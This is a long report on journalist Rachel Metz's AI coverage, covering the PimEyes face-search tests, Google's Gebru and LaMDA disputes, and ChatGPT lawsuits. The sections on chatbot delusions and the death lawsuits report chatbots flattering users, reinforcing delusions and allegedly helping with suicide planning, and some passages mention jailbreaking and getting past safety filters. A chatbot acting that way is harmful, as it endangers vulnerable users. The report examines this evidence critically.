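# Rachel Metz's reporting on AI companies at CNN and Bloomberg

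## Rachel Metz's career and the range of her AI coverage

Rachel Metz is a technology journalist who covers artificial intelligence for Bloomberg News. She covered AI at CNN Business before joining Bloomberg in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Her subjects include product launches, boardroom fights, and lawsuits over deaths that families blame on a chatbot. For some articles she tried the product herself, and for others she relied on named researchers, company papers, or anonymous sources.

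### From gadgets to machine learning

Metz graduated from the University of California, Berkeley, and reported on technology for the Associated Press from March 2007 to January 2012, according to the hiring notice in Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. She then became senior editor for mobile at MIT Technology Review, where she covered start-ups and reviewed gadgets from the San Francisco office. The ten latest articles on her MIT Technology Review profile date from August to October 2018, and most concern hardware, including virtual-reality headsets, a stick-on blood-pressure patch, and a company that put microchips in its employees' hands.

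Two of the ten are about machine learning, software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In MIT Technology Review's *Soon your doctor will be able to wirelessly track your health* (2018), Metz reported on a box MIT professor Dina Katabi had built. It fills a small apartment with a low-power radio signal, and a program works out people's breathing, gait and sleep from how the signal bounces off their bodies. Katabi said more than 200 homes had one.

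A month later, in MIT Technology Review's *The smartphone app that can tell you're depressed before you know it* (2018), Metz wrote about Mindstrong, a company that tried to detect mental illness from how people type and scroll. Its founder, Paul Dagum, had given 150 people standard cognitive tests, logged their phone use for a year and tested them again. He told Metz that the phone signals predicted the test results. In the article, she asked why anyone should believe this, but gave Dagum's own answer, which cited thousands of users and five years of clinical data. Srijan Sen, a University of Michigan psychiatrist who was trying the method on first-year doctors, said he did not yet know which patterns would predict depression.

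Metz was a senior writer at CNN Business, covering AI and virtual and augmented reality. Her articles there included pieces on the face-search site PimEyes and on disputes inside Google. According to a speaker's biography for the RAISE Summit, a technology conference, she has focused on AI for seven years, which means she began around the time she left the magazine. Since then she has also appeared regularly at industry conferences. In April 2026 the programme of HumanX, an AI conference in San Francisco, listed her for two sessions, one with Srinivas Narayanan on how OpenAI builds its products and one with Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere.

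### What she writes for Bloomberg

Most of Metz's Bloomberg work is company news. Readers without a Bloomberg subscription often read it in other outlets, which republish it under licence. The business magazine Fortune is one such outlet and lists the Bloomberg articles it has carried under her name. The 15 newest date from March 2024 to August 2026, and the next 15 go back to July 2023.

Of those 30 articles, 17 concern OpenAI or ChatGPT, and the headlines of two more mention OpenAI in passing. Twelve of the 30 are about money, deals or new companies, including Amazon's investment in the AI company Anthropic and Elon Musk's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI. Six follow executives and board members, among them Sam Altman, who returned as OpenAI's chief executive within two weeks of the board removing him in November 2023. Four report product launches and four report lawsuits. The remaining four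 are about the energy that AI models use, a US government decision on an Anthropic model, a faked recording of President Biden's voice, and the income a Caribbean island earns from its internet domain.

Three of the four lawsuit articles date from the first week of March 2024 and cover Musk's suit against OpenAI, which he helped found. All three lead with OpenAI's reply, and the last describes emails that OpenAI published to show that Musk had backed its plans to become a for-profit business.

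OpenAI's prominence readily explains the focus on the company. Its declared goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches or exceeds people on most intellectual tasks, though companies define it differently. But Fortune's editors may account for some of the focus, since they chose which articles to republish. Their list has 16 articles from 2024 and only five from 2025, which is weak evidence that Metz wrote less in 2025. Insurance Journal, a trade publication, carried four of her Bloomberg articles between September and December 2025, and only one of them appears in Fortune's list. The other three are about lawsuits or official concern over harm from ChatGPT. That selection is also skewed, because an insurance magazine has an obvious interest in liability, so neither list is representative of all her work.

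Syndicated headlines need the same care, because their emphasis may be the outlet's choice rather than Metz's. Insurance Journal ran an article of March 6, 2024 under the headline "OpenAI Fires Back at Musk Allegations With Trove of Emails". Fortune ran what is evidently the same article, with the same two reporters and the same subject, under a much longer headline that put Musk's support for a for-profit company first.

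### An alignment start-up, an energy study and an export order

In February 2024, Metz wrote about Synth Labs, a startup that hoped to sell tools for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. She reported that it had raised an undisclosed sum from Microsoft's venture fund and from First Spark Ventures, the fund of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt (Metz, 2024, *Microsoft, ex-Google CEO back startup that aims to make AI systems work*). Its software would test and steer large language models, programs that can write and answer questions because they are trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. A paper co-written by two of the founders gave an idea of the method. The researchers collected responses from two existing models, turned them into a dataset, and used it in an automated process that taught a chatbot to drop one topic and take up another.

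Metz pointed out that people disagree about what an AI system should be allowed to do. Nathan Lile, one of the founders, answered that customers could decide what alignment means "for your business or your personal preferences". That is customisation, a far narrower task than keeping control of AI systems smarter than people, which is also called alignment. The article's account of the tools comes from Lile and his co-founder Louis Castricato, and Metz quoted nobody outside the company on whether the tools work.

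In *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff*, Metz and Bass (2025) reported a study of reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face and Boris Gamazaychikov of the software company Salesforce ran 40 freely available models on the same hardware, gave each the same 1,000 prompts, and measured the electricity with a tool called CodeCarbon. Models with reasoning used on average 30 times more electricity than models without it. A slimmed-down version of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 50 watt hours without reasoning and 7,626 with it, about 150 times as much. One of Microsoft's Phi 4 models went from about 18 to 9,462. OpenAI's largest gpt-oss model rose less, from 5,313 on its low reasoning setting to 8,504 on high. The researchers attributed much of the increase to the amount of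 text that reasoning models produce.

Bloomberg first published different figures. Under the same title, the Bloomberg Law (2025) version of December 4 gave the average as 100 times. So did the copy in The Star (2025), a Malaysian newspaper, which put the DeepSeek model at 308,186 watt hours. The copy that Fortune posted on the afternoon of December 5 has the lower numbers. The two full copies otherwise agree, including on the Phi 4 result, so most likely someone found an error in the DeepSeek measurement, and correcting it lowered the average. Neither copy has a note about the change. A reader who found only the Malaysian copy would get a DeepSeek figure some 40 times too high.

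In June 2026 Metz and her Bloomberg colleague Josh Wingrove covered a clash between Anthropic and the US government over two AI models. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public with limits on questions about cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 was the same model without some of those limits, meant for selected institutions that defend computer systems. The government feared that users could "jailbreak" the models, or get round their safeguards, and barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either. Anthropic then switched both off worldwide. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that two weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Fable 5 stayed blocked despite having more safeguards, presumably because anyone could have used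 it.

Anthropic objected that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Wingrove and Metz could not establish what the company had done to satisfy the government. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), which covered the same letter the evening before, reported, as theirs did not, that the clearance covered more than 100 US institutions and that Amazon was among the companies whose warnings had preceded the ban. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune's *Fable and Mythos are back* that by July 2 the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 too, but had not set transparent rules for future releases. Metz also reported on unauthorized access to Mythos.

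### How the articles mark their sources

The Mythos 5 article is a good introduction to how reporters attribute information, because Wingrove and Metz used most of the conventions in a few hundred words. They quoted Lutnick from a letter "seen by Bloomberg News". That phrase, like "documentation viewed by Bloomberg", means that the reporters read a document their readers cannot inspect. The quotation is strong evidence of what Lutnick wrote, and Semafor's separate report supports it, but it is no evidence that he was right to judge that Anthropic had reduced the danger.

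When a reporter cites a spokesperson, the organisation is speaking officially and can be held to its words. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesperson, said that officials had "worked diligently" to keep America ahead in AI while protecting its security. The quotation shows the department's public position and little more. Anthropic's written statement is also an official position, but it includes a checkable claim that the company had received notice that it could restore Mythos 5 to a small group.

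Other facts came from "a person familiar with the matter", who wanted to stay anonymous because the talks were private. The reporter knows who such a source is but does not publish the name. "Familiar with" can describe someone who sat in the meetings or someone who heard about them afterwards, and readers usually cannot tell which. "According to two people familiar" is somewhat better, but the two may have learned the fact from the same place. In the Mythos 5 article, unnamed people said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had kept a hands-off role in the talks and that this had reduced friction. Both claims may well be right, but the second is an opinion about Amodei's effect on the negotiations, and it is hard to judge without knowing who holds it.

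OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and DeepSeek "did not immediately respond" to Metz and Bass about the energy study. This shows that the reporters asked before publishing, but not that the companies accepted the figures.

Metz is the only reporter bylined on 13 of the 30 articles in Fortune's sample and shares the byline on the other 17. (Fortune adds "and Bloomberg" to every byline, which credits the agency, not another reporter.) Two of the shared articles list four reporters. One covers the failed first attempt to bring Altman back to OpenAI, and the other covers his plans for a network of chip factories. A shared byline lists the reporters responsible for an article but doesn't show who found which fact, who knew the source or who wrote the text. Nobody outside the newsroom can safely credit Metz with an exclusive detail in a shared article, so the credit belongs to the group.

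Metz does not appear to have published her own position on AI risk. In the Synth Labs article she described the tendency of AI software to depart from its builders' wishes, in her own voice, as "a potentially dangerous issue", but that remark is not a view on how likely a catastrophe is or what governments should do. She gave opinions more freely in her magazine writing. In the Mindstrong article she wrote that "most of us wouldn't want our employers anywhere near our mental health data", an opinion about privacy that she did not attribute to anyone else. The warnings and reassurances about AI in her news reports mostly come from the people and companies she covers and are not evidence of her own views.

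## Tests, interviews and lawsuits: harm from AI products

Metz's most direct evidence of harm comes from trying a product herself. In May 2021, while at CNN Business, she tested PimEyes, a website that searches the internet for photos of a particular face. Anyone with internet access could use it, whereas Clearview AI, a better-known face-search company, limited its service to law enforcement.

### A search engine for faces

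PimEyes told Metz that its software looks for pictures of people across the web and measures the facial features in each one. It stores those measurements with the web address of the photo, but not the photo itself. When a user uploads a picture, the software measures that face too and shows the photos with the closest measurements. An ordinary image search such as Google Images looks for similar pictures rather than a specific person, so it showed Metz many dark-haired women in glasses.

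For CNN Business' *Anyone can use this powerful facial-recognition tool*, Metz bought a $29.99 monthly subscription to the tool, which allowed 25 full searches a day. She searched for herself with old and new photos, with and without glasses, and with different hairstyles. Many of the results were wrong, including pornographic images of women who looked like her. The correct ones were mostly familiar, such as work headshots and stills from old gadget videos, but a blurry photo from a friend's wedding in 2013 surprised her. It showed only part of her face, in profile at the edge of the frame, with her eyes apparently closed.

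PimEyes did not display names, but Metz could find her own name from a selfie in a few clicks. That was an easy case, since news sites publish journalists' names next to their faces. So she searched for a friend in another line of work, with his consent, and one of the first results came from his website, which had his name in its address. She also searched with selfies of several consenting colleagues. The results included her boss's wedding and a college photo of a fellow reporter that had become a meme. In multiple cases she needed only a click or two to find a name.

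PimEyes told users to search only for themselves. Metz sometimes had to tick a box in a pop-up agreeing to this, but the site didn't check whose face she uploaded. Someone who signed emails as "PimEyes Team" and refused an interview confirmed that the company had no way to enforce the rule. The person argued that people can misuse any tool, and that an open site at least lets victims of harassment search for their own faces.

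Metz then looked at archived copies of the site. In October 2018, it invited users to upload a photo of anyone they wanted to find, with Angelina Jolie and Donald Trump as examples. The emphasis on privacy appeared in July 2020, shortly after news articles about stalking. PimEyes did not explain the change, though it said new owners had bought the site that year, a claim Metz could not verify. The archived pages make it hard to accept that people who searched for others were merely abusing a privacy tool.

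Metz's few searches proved that a stranger could identify some people from a selfie, but not how often this would work. She knew everyone she searched for, so she could tell which results were right, whereas a stranger would have had to guess and might have picked a lookalike. Clare Garvie, who studies facial recognition at Georgetown Law, raised this danger after searching for her own face and noticing that most of the wrong results were similar-looking white women in their thirties. PimEyes claimed about 90% accuracy, but Metz's test neither supports nor refutes that figure because she did not publish a count of right and wrong matches.

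### Cher Scarlett's opt-out

In early 2022 Metz sent her article to Cher Scarlett, a software engineer and labor activist, after the two had discussed Scarlett's strange experience with photo tagging on Facebook. Scarlett subscribed to PimEyes within minutes. She searched for her own face and found explicit images from 2005, when she was 19 and, she said, people had coerced her into sexual acts on camera. She did not fully remember the events and had not known that the pictures were online. Metz blamed herself for the discovery in *She thought a dark moment in her past was forgotten*.

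Scarlett asked PimEyes in mid-March to remove her from its results. The company approved the request about three weeks later, on April 5, three days after she published an account of what happened. It told her by email that results containing her face "are removed from our system". Giorgi Gobronidze, who said he had bought PimEyes the previous December, told Metz that approval generally takes no more than 24 hours.

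On May 19, Metz paid for a month's access and checked, with Scarlett's permission. A recent photo returned 73 results, but her subscription let her see only two, and neither was explicit. She then uploaded a photo from 2005, which Scarlett said was the one she had sent with her opt-out request. It brought up many explicit images next to recent photos of Scarlett from news articles. Anyone with one of the old pictures could therefore have used the site to find out who she was now.

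Gobronidze acknowledged that the opt-out does not work the way people expect. When PimEyes approves a request, it blocks the addresses of photos similar to the one submitted, but it can miss some. Its software also keeps searching the web and may find the same pictures at other addresses. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Northeastern University, compared the process to whack-a-mole. Gobronidze recommended submitting several photos and said the company was working to improve its matching.

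Gobronidze also argued that the real problem was the people who had uploaded the images, since removing a search engine would not remove the images. That's true, and a search can help someone find pictures they want taken down. But it did not help Scarlett much. She does not own the copyright, and the websites ignored her takedown requests. PimEyes let anyone search for her without proving who they were, yet required an ID or passport from people who wanted to opt out.

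One failed removal disproves what the company told Scarlett in its email, but it does not show how many removals fail. Copies of her pictures were on many websites, so hers was probably a hard case. Someone with three photos online might well disappear from the results after one request.

### "The Chatbot Delusions"

For "The Chatbot Delusions", a feature in Bloomberg Businessweek, Metz and her colleague Ellen Huet spent two months interviewing nearly twenty people who had experienced delusions after using chatbots or were coping with a loved one's delusions. Many had never spoken about it publicly. According to the feature's Online Journalism Awards entry, the two also reported on how large AI companies were responding internally, and the online version included excerpts from people's chats. The feature was a finalist for AI reporting by a large newsroom.

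The excerpts matter as evidence because they record what the chatbot wrote, which someone who has recovered from a delusion may not remember accurately. But a few passages from a very long chat may not be typical of it, and they don't show how healthy the person was before the chat began.

Other newsrooms have published similar accounts. In CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, Micky Small, a 54-year-old woman in Los Angeles, described going to the beach for a sunset date with Aven, a writer ChatGPT had made up. A man named James told Michigan Public (2026) that he had believed he was talking to "a digital god" and "got dopamine from every prompt". What he described was closer to addiction than to earlier cases of people believing a chatbot had a mind, as a Google engineer did with the company's LaMDA system in 2022.

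The stories have a lot in common, particularly the hours of rambling conversation in which a chatbot keeps agreeing with the user. These similarities are suggestive, but less so than they look, because all five people CBS interviewed belonged to a support group for people who say they have had AI-fueled delusions, where reporters won't meet heavy users who came to no harm. Many of the stories in the group that Michigan Public covered involve ChatGPT, but some involve Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. ChatGPT is also the most popular chatbot, so its share of the stories doesn't show that it is more dangerous than the others.

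The companies had begun to respond by August 2025. OpenAI acknowledged rare cases in which ChatGPT "fell short at recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", according to a Slashdot summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. It had hired a clinical psychiatrist that March and said it was developing better ways to detect distress and would remind users to take breaks. Anthropic said it had changed Claude's base instructions. The Journal's reporters read more than 100 unusually long chats from a set of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, and found signs of delusion in dozens. Their method did not depend on people coming forward, but because they chose the longest chats, it doesn't show how common delusion is in ordinary use either.

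### Whether chatbots cause delusions

In October 2025 OpenAI published an estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, Michigan Public reported. With 800 million weekly users, that comes to 560,000 people, the number in an article from the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

Interviews can't provide a number like this, but it doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. In any group of 800 million people, some would be manic or psychotic in a given week even without chatbots, and many ChatGPT users in that state would presumably type about it. To find out whether the chatbot adds to their number, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who don't use it, or follow people from before they start. OpenAI also produced the estimate about its own product, and "possible signs" falls well short of a diagnosis.

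Clinical researchers have so far studied mostly individual cases. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and his team analyzed reports of people who became delusional while using chatbots. Morrin explained in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that these people clearly had delusional beliefs but did not seem to have the hallucinations or disordered thinking that would suggest a chronic illness such as schizophrenia. This gives some reason to think that these were not simply ordinary psychotic illnesses in people who happened to use chatbots. In the same article, Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist who studies mental health, said that AI does not create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions.

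It is rarely possible to tell from a single case which of several possible causes was responsible. Psychiatrists have described a woman whose delusions first appeared while she was using chatbots intensively. The delusions went away after hospital treatment but returned three months later. By then she had stopped her antipsychotic medication and restarted prescription stimulants, and she was still using chatbots heavily. Any of these could have contributed to the relapse.

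Evidence that chatbots make existing delusions worse is stronger. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) reports that chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs, some of them dangerous. The researchers analyzed the conversations themselves, so the finding doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But they studied people who had become delusional, so the study can't show how many other users were flattered in the same way and stayed well.

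Later papers have tried to explain the pattern. Dupré (2026) described one in *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis*. It sets out which design features may feed a delusional spiral, but this is still a hypothesis. In October 2026, *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Dupré, 2026) covered another paper, which argues that extensive chatbot use can be linked to severe outcomes, including suicide. Such a link could run in either direction, since people who are already unwell or isolated may use chatbots more. On present evidence, chatbots very probably deepen some people's delusions, but it is still unknown whether they often start delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

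### The ChatGPT death lawsuits

Courts now face the same question about individual deaths. A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff's lawyers set out what they say happened and why the defendant is liable. No judge or jury has tested those claims yet, so a reporter who covers a complaint accurately has established only that someone made the allegations. The same caution applies to the defendant's answer.

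In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They alleged that ChatGPT had isolated Raine from his family, helped him plan his suicide and offered to help him write a note. According to the summary in Insurance Journal, Metz and her colleague Erik Larson reported the following month that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was "encouraged" by a recent talk with Altman about chatbot harms.

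OpenAI answered the complaint on November 25. According to Metz's report, republished by Insurance Journal (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Its lawyers said the chatbot had directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. They also said he had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that people he had asked for help had ignored him. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that they also argued Raine had broken the terms of use and disguised his intentions to get past the safety filters.

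Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing". He said OpenAI was blaming a teenager for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to work.

Much of what both sides say could be true. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and still give dangerous help in between, and OpenAI has said that its safeguards around suicide can break down in long chats. The full chat history should show what ChatGPT wrote, but whether Raine would have lived without it is harder to establish.

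In December, Metz and Madlin Mekelburg covered what they reported was the first suit to blame OpenAI for a homicide. Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025. Adams' estate alleges that for months ChatGPT confirmed his belief that people were spying on him and trying to kill him, and portrayed his mother as one of them. According to the complaint, he also came to believe that he had made the chatbot conscious. The estate is also suing Altman and Microsoft, alleging that Microsoft profited from the model and helped bring it to market.

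OpenAI called the deaths "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said it would review the filings. A Microsoft representative declined to comment immediately.

The copy in Insurance Journal (2025) carefully separates what the reporters knew from what the lawyers alleged. It cites the police and the state medical examiner for the killing and the suicide, and the complaint for the chatbot's alleged influence. The case had not yet appeared on the court's public docket, so the reporters explained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had shared a copy of the complaint and a filing receipt. They also noted that Soelberg had posted numerous videos of himself scrolling through his chats. The videos provide evidence of what ChatGPT wrote that is independent of the estate's lawyers, although Soelberg chose what to show.

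Soelberg had used GPT-4o, which critics had already called too flattering. OpenAI said that GPT-5, its successor, gave 39% fewer "undesired answers" than GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations.

No trial has yet tested the Adams estate's claims. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or gave people information on how to harm themselves. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* explains that coordination puts the preliminary stages before one court because the cases raise common questions. Coordination does not mean that the court thinks the claims are true.

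The Adams estate's suit later joined the coordinated cases, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Soelberg's estate has brought a separate suit in federal court. OpenAI tried to stop it, but the court let it continue without deciding who is right. The coordinated cases were still at an early stage in August 2026, when Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

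State governments have since sued too. On October 14, 2026, eight attorneys general, from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, announced lawsuits accusing OpenAI of various illegal practices. California's attorney general was not among them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states had coordinated, shared the same outside lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages, so the lawsuits do not represent eight separate judgments that the company broke the law.

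## Named researchers and documents: two disputes at Google

Two of Metz's CNN articles about Google rely mostly on named sources and documents. CNN's *How one employee's exit shook Google and the AI industry* describes how Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, lost her job after co-writing a paper on the risks of large language models. At least one syndicated copy has no byline, but *Stochastic Parrots*, a list of press coverage on the University of Washington's website, credits the article to Metz and dates it March 11, 2021.

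### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In September 2020 Gebru sent a private Twitter message to Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, asking whether Bender had written anything about the ethics of large language models. Gebru later told the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure that colleagues at Google had been asking her team what to consider, and that she wanted a paper to cite instead of emailing them Bender's tweets. By late 2020 Google was using such models for nearly all English-language searches.

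Bender had no paper to offer, so she suggested writing one together and sent an outline within two days. A month later they submitted it to FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Their co-authors included Margaret Mitchell, who led the Ethical AI team with Gebru.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) drew on earlier studies to argue that building ever larger models carries several risks. Training them uses a lot of energy. One study estimated that a single training procedure released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. Text from the internet also over-represents some groups. OpenAI collected the training text for GPT-2, an early model, by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. The paper recommended collecting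 only as much text as a project can document, because otherwise nobody can find out what is wrong with it.

They also doubted that larger models would bring researchers closer to machines that understand language. They argued that a model learns from the form of text and has no access to its meaning, so it may pass a comprehension test by picking up on patterns in the test. People still tend to read meaning into fluent text, which makes them easy to mislead. The paper's title, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," compares a language model to a parrot that strings words together by probability.

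The doubt about larger models now looks weakest, because models that work on the same principle have become far more capable since 2021, although this does not settle whether they understand anything. The warning about fluent text seems more justified now that some chatbot users have come to believe they were talking to a conscious being.

### Resigned or fired

In late November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru described the demand to Bloomberg within days, according to *Google ethics researcher's departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers* (Kahn, 2020). *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), a fuller account in WIRED, reports that Kacholia had a document listing the paper's faults but told Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, to read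 it to Gebru rather than send it. According to Gebru's memory and notes, it said the paper was too bleak and treated some topics "casually".

On December 1, Gebru emailed Kacholia, offering to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made its reviews more transparent in future. Otherwise, she would leave once she had time to make sure her team was stable. The same day, she wrote to a mailing list for women at the AI lab Google Brain and accused the company of silencing marginalized people. Kacholia turned down the offer the next day and wrote that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects".

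Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, told staff that the company accepted Gebru's decision to resign. Gebru said Google had fired her. Her offer to resign gives Google's version some basis, but she had proposed to leave later, and Google ended her employment at once. Kacholia also complained that parts of the mailing-list email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". That is a reason to dismiss someone rather than to accept a resignation, so "fired" seems closer to what happened.

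### Google's reasons for rejecting the paper

Dean gave the company's reasons in an email to staff, which Platformer published in full alongside Gebru's email in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that Google requires two weeks to review a paper and that the authors had shared theirs a day before the deadline. He also wrote that the paper ignored too much relevant research, including newer work on making models more efficient and less biased.

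Gebru denied that two weeks was a requirement. She told CNN that her team had examined 140 recent papers and found that most were submitted and approved within a day. If that is correct, Google rarely enforced the rule, though it may still have been official policy. But the count comes from one side of the dispute, and CNN did not say in the article whether it had checked the figures. A protest letter from Google employees also used internal review data against Dean, according to Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits*. Those data may well come from the same analysis.

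Vice reported that the authors submitted the paper for internal review on October 7 and received approval the next day. VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020) dates the approval to September and attributes it to Bengio and a subject expert. October is more likely, since Gebru first wrote to Bender in September. Dean acknowledged in his email that the paper had approval before the authors submitted it to the conference. He was defending Google's decision, so his admission is better evidence of the approval than anything Gebru's supporters said about it.

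The complaint about missing research is harder to judge, because Dean did not name the studies he meant. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) is based on the draft, which Bender had supplied. The draft had 128 references and mentioned several attempts to make models smaller and cheaper and to measure their bias. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that the company had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review.

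Even if Dean was right about the gaps, authors can usually fix missing citations in a revision. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, and in 2022 Bloomberg reported that a Google paper had cited it. Dean's reasons do little to explain why Google wanted the paper withdrawn, but they also don't prove that the company was protecting its products. Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper or why. Some people suspected the reason was the paper's closeness to search and advertising, while others suspected a turf fight with teams at Google that also worked on responsible AI.

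### Mitchell's firing and the evidence CNN had

Google fired Mitchell on February 19, 2021, and said she had taken confidential documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell told CNN she had "no doubt" that the real reasons were her advocacy on race and gender and her support for Gebru. Fortune (2021) reported that her union had raised the possibility of retaliation earlier, when Google suspended her access to its network.

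According to Simonite's sources inside Google, Mitchell had written a script to retrieve her notes on alleged discrimination from her work email, so she probably did copy material. That does not prove the copying was why Google fired her, because a company can use a real violation as a pretext. To judge the reason, an outsider would need to know what was in the files and how Google treated other employees who did the same.

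For the story, CNN's journalists viewed the Twitter messages between Gebru and Bender. They also obtained a memo in which Dean announced that human resources staff would review "sensitive" departures, and audio of a staff meeting where he talked about regaining researchers' trust. When asked, Google did not say whether the audio was genuine. Gebru confirmed that the mailing-list email was hers, and Bender confirmed that the authors had sent their draft to more than 30 researchers for comment.

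Other parts rely on one person's account. Gebru said that people at Google called her "difficult" when she complained, but she had no documentation. Her colleague Alex Hanna had heard similar stories from Gebru and Mitchell, so her knowledge was secondhand. Hanna also described Google's interviews with the team as "interrogation sessions", based on what Mitchell and others had told her.

### Whether companies can police their own research

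More broadly, the article is about whether a company can be trusted to study the harms of its own technology. The United States had very few laws on AI, so companies largely made their own rules, and teams like Gebru's could help hold them to account. Google responded that it had hundreds of people working on responsible AI and had produced more than 200 publications on it in the past year. These figures are evidence that Google allowed plenty of such work, but the publication count leaves out any papers the company stopped, which matter most here.

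Another Google researcher, Nicholas Carlini, complained that company lawyers had changed a paper on language models to play down the problems it reported. In what appears to be the same case, Google told Reuters that it had corrected legal terms. Bender told CNN that everything Google published now had "a big asterisk next to it". The FAccT conference suspended Google's sponsorship. Gebru had helped found the conference but had no part in the decision, according to its co-chair. Metz had also reported in February that some Google staff had quit in protest, according to ZDNet's *Ethics of AI*.

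The blocked paper shows that managers could overrule an approval and that the authors had no independent body to appeal to, though one case can't show how often Google blocks research. Google's later changes did not fix this. A source at the company told Simonite that papers on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams, which gives more say to people with a commercial interest. The question of company control over research came up again in 2024, when OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team after disputes over safety research.

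Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Dean stayed at Google until the summer of 2026, when news broke that he was leaving, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026).

### The engineer who thought LaMDA was sentient

In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine told The Washington Post that, after hundreds of conversations with the unreleased chatbot LaMDA, he believed it had become conscious. Google had put him on paid leave. Lemoine linked the leave to the ethics concerns he had raised and mentioned what had happened to Mitchell, while the Post reported that he was put on leave for breaching confidentiality. Two days after the Post's story, Metz (2022) reported how AI researchers had reacted in *No, Google's AI is not sentient*.

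Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of large language models, told Metz that LaMDA was a "glorified version" of auto-complete. When someone types "I'm hungry and want to go to a", a phone may suggest "restaurant", but only because that word is statistically likely to come next.

Kahn (2022) explained in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that LaMDA had learned from transcripts of human conversations. People often talk about their feelings, so a program that imitates them well will do the same whether or not it feels anything. What LaMDA wrote about itself was therefore almost worthless as evidence for Lemoine's claim that it was sentient, or able to feel.

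Marcus went further and said that nobody should think auto-complete is conscious, "even on steroids". His conclusion doesn't follow, because predicting words is the task Google trained LaMDA to do, and we can infer little from the task about what goes on inside the program. Similarly, evolution favoured whatever helped animals reproduce, and some of them became able to feel pain. To rule out sentience, Marcus would have needed to say what it requires and why LaMDA lacked it. Bender and colleagues had argued that a language model has no intention to communicate and no model of the world, but their argument was about whether it understands language, and a newborn baby can feel pain without understanding language.

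Gebru told Metz that Lemoine was a victim of companies' claims that conscious or general AI was near. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had tweeted that large neural networks might be "slightly conscious". Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google Research, had written that talking to LaMDA felt increasingly like talking to something intelligent. Such hype may well explain Lemoine's belief, though Miles Brundage of OpenAI did not think his company's statements had contributed. The hype has no bearing on whether the belief was true. DAIR's *Stochastic Parrots Day* lists an engineer's claim that chatbots are sentient among the harms the 2021 paper had warned about, and so assumes the claim was false.

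Google said that ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and found that the evidence did not support them. It added that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that, as far as it knew, nobody else had made such sweeping claims. It is unclear whether those people could have noticed sentience as they would an obvious fault, because nobody knows how a sentient chatbot would behave differently from a good imitation.

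### Expert agreement as evidence

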